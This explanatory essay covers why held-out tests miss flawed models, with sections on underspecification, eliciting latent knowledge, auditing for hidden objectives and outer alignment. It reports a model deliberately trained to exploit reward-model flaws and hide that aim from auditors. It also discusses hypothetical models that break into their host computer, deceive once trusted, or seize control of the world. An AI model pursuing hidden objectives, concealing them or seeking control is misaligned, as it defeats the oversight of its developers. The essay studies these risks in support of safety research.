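Developers usually check a model on data held out from training. This is a good test of excess risk, since the average loss on enough held-out examples is close to the risk. It rarely reveals a gap between the optimum and the intended model, because held-out examples have the same distribution and kind of label as the training examples. A model that predicts health-care costs well also does well on held-out costs. In the skin-cancer example, the model that relies on the ink does better on held-out images than the intended model does.

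Two predictors that give the same output for every input the training distribution can produce have the same risk under any loss. No number of held-out examples from that distribution can distinguish them, even if their outputs differ on every input they receive later.

A designer could compare the trained model with the optimum. For image generators the optimum has a formula, but for a language model it is the true distribution of text, which nobody knows. A developer who measures the average log loss therefore can't tell how much of it is unavoidable. Comparing the trained model with the intended one requires a separate measurement of what the designer wanted, such as the health records that Obermeyer and colleagues used. Often no such measurement exists.

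### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same risk. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. With S for the number of people who can still catch the disease, I for the number infected and N for the population, infections change at the rate

dI/dt = (b · S/N − 1/D) · I

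where b is the transmission rate and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate b − 1/D. Case counts from these weeks reveal that difference but not b or D separately. The table works out two cases that fit the same early data.

| Transmission rate per day | Days infectious | Early growth per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
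|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10% | 1.5% |

A health ministry that chose between these models by their fit would be choosing at random between two very different forecasts. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

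Large neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model has, and nobody can list the predictors that fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on held-out data, then gave them stress tests. A stress test may compare groups within the data, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or, as in the ink experiment, alter one feature of an example and see whether the output changes.

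One application used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for object recognition. The researchers trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, and 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, which had already been trained on a much larger collection. The BiT copies shared that earlier training and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

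| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied about twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its score on altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best held-out score would not reliably have yielded a robust one. BiT was much more accurate on altered images, but its copies still differed.

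D'Amour and colleagues also studied BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapted to particular tasks. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed about equally well with human judgements (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The stress test compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. In some models, the difference between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7. In others the correlation was only 0.3, so the training task hardly constrained how much a model relied on gender.

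Medical models showed the same problem to a lesser degree. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the smaller sample didn't easily explain the extra variation. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions. Accuracy varied between copies within several skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance in only one of them.

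### What differences between copies can reveal

Retraining a model several times helps show why it failed a stress test. If the optimum depends on a misleading cue such as surgical ink, all copies should fail in much the same way. If some copies fail and others pass with the same held-out score, the data allow a good solution but training doesn't reliably select it.

If the optimum depends on the cue, the designer has to change the data or the objective, and the new model may score lower on the old test. If instead the copies disagree, she can keep the objective and choose a copy that passes the stress test, with little or no loss of held-out accuracy.

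Differences between copies are stronger evidence than similarities. If every copy fails, the optimum may rely on the cue, or the copies may share a bias, such as the tendency of neural networks to use conspicuous features. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed explores only a few of the predictors that fit the data. A property that never varies between copies might still vary if the designer changed something else.

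*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with forecasts of the volatility of American shares, meaning how much their prices move in a day. The study combined four types of neural network with three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times. It found no statistically significant difference in average error between 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. A simple linear model designed by economists did slightly better than all 12 combinations.

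The researchers then trained networks from identical starting weights, on the same data in the same order, changing only the optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than retraining with either optimiser alone. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

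Squared error makes such a combination likely near the optimum. Suppose the unpredictable part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasts each miss the conditional mean by 0.1 on average, in unrelated ways. The typical error of each is

√(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005

which is only 0.5% above the minimum. But the typical difference between the two forecasts is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, or 14% of the error. The noisier the outcome, the harder it is to notice such differences in the score.

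The models disagreed about the same held-out days, so no change of distribution was involved. Whether the disagreement matters depends on how the forecasts are used. When Cortesi and colleagues used them to build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs. An investor who pays for each trade would care about this, but someone who wants only an estimate of tomorrow's volatility might not.

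### When people supply the answers

A stress test needs correct answers for the new inputs. Developers can pixelate a photograph of a dog and still know that it shows a dog. If a model can answer questions that the people checking it cannot, they may have no correct answers to test it with.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that they show a normal picture even though the diamond is gone. The system's internal calculations may reflect the theft, and its owners want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions truthfully from those calculations.

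The owners can train the reporter on scenes where people know the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. One reports what the system knows, and the other reports what a person who saw the footage would believe. The two agree whenever people judge the scene correctly and differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get all of them right. A reporter that tells the truth and one that imitates human beliefs then both make no errors, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. If the thief's trick fools the labellers in 20 scenes, the truthful reporter is marked wrong on those 20 and the imitator on none. The optimum is now the wrong reporter, and a larger training set of the same kind would favour it more clearly. Careful labelling can at best correct those 20 labels, which leaves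 the two reporters tied again.

This is a thought experiment, and a real network might learn the truthful reporter because it is simpler, or it might learn something between the two. But part of the difficulty already exists in chat assistants, because a rater who can't tell a persuasive false answer from a true one gives both the same score.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

Another approach is to examine the model for signs of what it has learned to pursue. Testing whether this works requires someone who already knows what the model pursues. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

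They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their flaws. First they trained it on invented documents that described a list of such flaws, for example that reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and kept others back. The model went on to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. It was also trained not to reveal this aim when asked. <br>

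Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams that identified the objective could study the model's internal workings and search its training data as well as talk to it. The fourth team could only talk to it and did not identify the objective.

The result is more encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, than for outsiders. But the teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, and the invented documents left written evidence in the training data. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such trace. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same task to AI agents. Combining the findings of many attempts improved the results, but a single agent usually missed the objective, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such objective.

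### Checking the objective on paper

Because testing the trained model is difficult, a designer might check the objective before training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of matching the loss function to what people want. He separates this from the question of which objective the model follows internally. Hubinger has also proposed a strict test, in which a loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals.

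The test is demanding because it applies to every optimal model. For any optimal model, there could be a second one that first breaks into the computer it runs on and then gives exactly the same answers. A loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both, so the second model is also optimal, and no such loss passes the test. One could count everything the model does to the computer as part of its output, but then the loss would have to cover all of that too.

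It is also unclear which inputs a model has to be optimal on. A lookup table that stores the correct answers for a finite training set gets a perfect score but may do anything on new inputs. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a 2021 post by Lukas Finnveden, discusses the alternatives. For chess, a program can check who won. For images labelled by people, one can ask what the labeller would have answered. For a language model, a new prompt usually has no correct continuation, so one has to imagine a much larger collection of text that the training text came from.

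Finnveden considers several ways to define that collection. One is to ask how people would generalise if they became very good at predicting the training text, but this gives little guidance about models that surpass people. Another is to take all the ways history could have gone since some past date, given random quantum events, and keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same text. The text not used for training in these histories then serves as the test. Finnveden admits that this second approach is contrived.

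In a comment, the researcher Abram Demski argues that prediction is not a well-defined objective until someone specifies a loss and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing any data). If "optimal" instead means optimal on whatever the model will meet in use, the definition is clear enough, but nobody can evaluate the model against it in advance without predicting the future.

### Does good prediction include changing the world?

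The bank that set interest rates could reduce its prediction error by changing how many borrowers defaulted. Finnveden accepts that an objective may fail Hubinger's test in such cases. A system that predicts what a camera will record might do best by making the world as predictable as possible, if its predictions influence people.

Finnveden thinks the optimum is harmless for many other tasks, because a model that must answer every question correctly cannot pursue anything else. The post also discusses an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. Some researchers worry that a few of these programs would simulate beings with their own goals, who would predict accurately until people trusted them and then give misleading predictions. Finnveden replies that misleading predictions are wrong, so the problem is a failure to reach the optimum. But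 such a predictor could still do perfectly on the training and validation data, so held-out tests would not expose it.

The researcher Rohin Shah agrees with this reply but doubts that optimal prediction is safe in general. He argues that if we count everything a system could do, the best strategy may be to take control of the world and then ask itself only easy questions. Finnveden answers with a narrower definition, in which an optimal model predicts each word it is asked to predict as well as possible, and its effect on later questions doesn't count.

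The two definitions can favour different behaviour. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 point of loss now but makes the next ten questions easier, which reduces the loss on each by half a point. A model that minimises its total loss should give the wrong answer, because doing so lowers the total by 4 points. Under the narrower definition, the wrong answer is a mistake. If some text would persuade researchers to hand over control, a model that is optimal under this narrower definition would produce it only where it was the correct prediction.

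Finnveden expects ordinary supervised training to follow the narrower definition, because each wrong answer makes the network less likely to repeat it. Shah tentatively agrees for plain gradient descent, but not when developers also tune the training process from outside. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training support this exception.

The narrower definition excludes side channels, meaning any influence other than the model's official output. Finnveden excludes them because supervised training probably gives a model no incentive to use them in any particular way, and because developers can guard against them separately. Shah objects that a system would then count as aligned merely because it has no harmful options. He asks whether an image classifier would still be outer aligned if its training data swapped the labels for cats and dogs, or labelled people as gorillas.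 Finnveden would call such a classifier aligned but less useful, though he concedes that the term may not apply to it at all.

The narrower definition addresses whether an optimal predictor would seek influence, not whether the designer chose the right thing to predict. This is a serious limitation for the cases in this report. A perfect predictor of health-care costs doesn't seek influence, so its objective would seem to pass the test, even though it directs help away from sicker patients. Turner's objection that optima are the wrong thing to examine applies to both definitions.

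### How one error can escape a test

Two 2026 papers on what tests can prove at first seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) considers a case in which researchers compare an AI agent's values with their own before letting it act. Let f(x) be the value people give to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the agent gives it, both between 0 and 1. The researchers accept the agent if f and g differ on at most a share d of all states. The agent then acts to bring about the states it values most.

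The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but the fourth is the one it will choose. Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if strong enough optimisation always drives the expected value to people down to its minimum. They prove that if people's values differ between states and no state is perfect (f is below 1 everywhere), some catastrophic agent passes the test exactly when

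d ≥ 1 / (number of states)

The proof is short. If d is below the threshold, the agent cannot disagree about even one state, so g equals f. Otherwise, g can match f on every state except the worst, whose value it sets to 1. If people consider m states perfect and their values take at least three levels, the threshold rises to (m + 1) divided by the number of states, because the agent must also undervalue every perfect state to be certain of avoiding them.

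With 20 switches, there are about a million states. An agent that is wrong about only one of them agrees with people on 99.9999% of them, and a check of 10,000 states picked at random has about a 1% chance of finding the error. The agent will still choose that state if it can find it, because it searches for the states it values most rather than sampling at random.

How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the optimisation. One of the optimisers in the paper follows the same formula as the ideal chat assistant. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(k · g(x)), where k plays the role of 1/β. If the four railway states start out equally likely, their average value to people falls from 0.50 before optimisation to 0.26 for k = 10 and 0.006 for k = 50.

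The result is even stronger when states vary continuously, as positions do. The researchers can require that f and g have only a small probability of differing by more than a small tolerance. However small the probability and the tolerance are, some catastrophic agent meets the requirement. It agrees with people almost everywhere but has a narrow spike of high value at the state they like least.

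A third version assumes that the agent cares about everything people care about and prefers more of each good thing, but makes different trade-offs. Suppose a and b are two such things, limited to a total of 10, and people value 2a + b while the agent values a + 2b. People would choose 10 units of a, for a value of 20. The agent chooses 10 units of b, which people value at 10. In general, if no good thing in a state can increase without reducing another, some agent of this type prefers that state to all others. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

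Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such agents exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The agent with the spike is an artificial example, and they expect most natural agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger requires knowing which values training tends to produce, which their model doesn't cover.

One proposal is to limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantiliser picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. If the agent with 20 switches picked from its top 1% of states, it would choose the crash about once in 10,000 times, because that group contains about 10,000 states. This is a large improvement, but a busy junction may need many decisions a day, so the agent could still choose the crash.

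### Certifying a model on many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, are more optimistic. They propose replacing the single training objective with a large collection of specific requirements. Each consists of a loss ℓ, a data distribution D and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable expected loss. With T for the distribution from which the requirements come, the goal is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating a random requirement:

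P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T and x from D

The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate people. Most driving is routine, so a model can lower its average loss by predicting more accurately where people drive on a wide road, even if it becomes worse at avoiding rare hazards. If imitation and avoiding collisions are separate requirements, good imitation can't make up for collisions. Once the model has met the threshold for routine driving, training doesn't reward further improvement there.

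The held-out test then uses requirements that played no part in training, as well as new examples. One procedure is to draw n new requirements, check each on k new examples, and accept the model only if it passes every time. For losses between 0 and 1, suppose the model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by a margin of more than γ. By a standard inequality, such a violation escapes notice with probability at most exp(−2kγ²). The probability that the model passes all n checks is therefore at most

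exp(−nε · (1 − exp(−2kγ²)))

For ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad model, 600 requirements with 35 examples each are enough, or 21,000 examples in total. These numbers don't depend on the model's size or type. But passing doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being good, since that also depends on how common bad models are.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation of a requirement by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold. Estimating how much worse a model scores on new requirements than on its training requirements, with an error of at most ε, takes on the order of 1/ε² new requirements in the worst case, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. This holds even if the exact result for each requirement is known.

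The simplest method also needs about 1/ε³ examples, because small samples exaggerate violations. Suppose each example has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is 0.5. The model exactly meets the requirement, but in a sample of k examples its average loss will often exceed 0.5 by chance, so the expected score is 1/(8k) instead of zero. Averaging over more requirements doesn't remove this bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua correct it by comparing scores from whole samples with scores from their halves, and they use only a few examples for most checks. Together, these changes reduce the number of examples to about 1/ε², which they prove is the best possible rate.

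One training method repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model handles badly, and trains again. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The method provably meets all the training requirements on average over this random choice, provided that some single model could meet them all by some margin and that each round of training comes close enough to its optimum. It is still an open question how many training requirements a learner needs before it also meets new ones.

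The certificate allows a small share of violations, so it is compatible with the railway result. If each requirement tested the agent's assessment of a single state, an agent that is wrong about one state in a million would easily violate fewer than 1% of them. A requirement about the agent's actions would be much more effective. For example, the agent would immediately fail a test that counted collisions while it operated a simulated junction. This works only if the list of requirements includes collisions and the simulation is close enough to real use. Trials of clinical models have to observe actual patients for the same reason.

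The guarantees also assume that nobody uses the test results to choose or adjust the model. A developer who fixes each failure and retests on the same requirements is training on them, and needs new requirements for the next test.

Most importantly, all of this depends on the distribution of requirements, which someone has to construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of a task uncovered. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but the agent might share blind spots with the model it is testing. If every requirement for a health-care programme measured need by spending, a model that predicts cost could pass all 600 of them.
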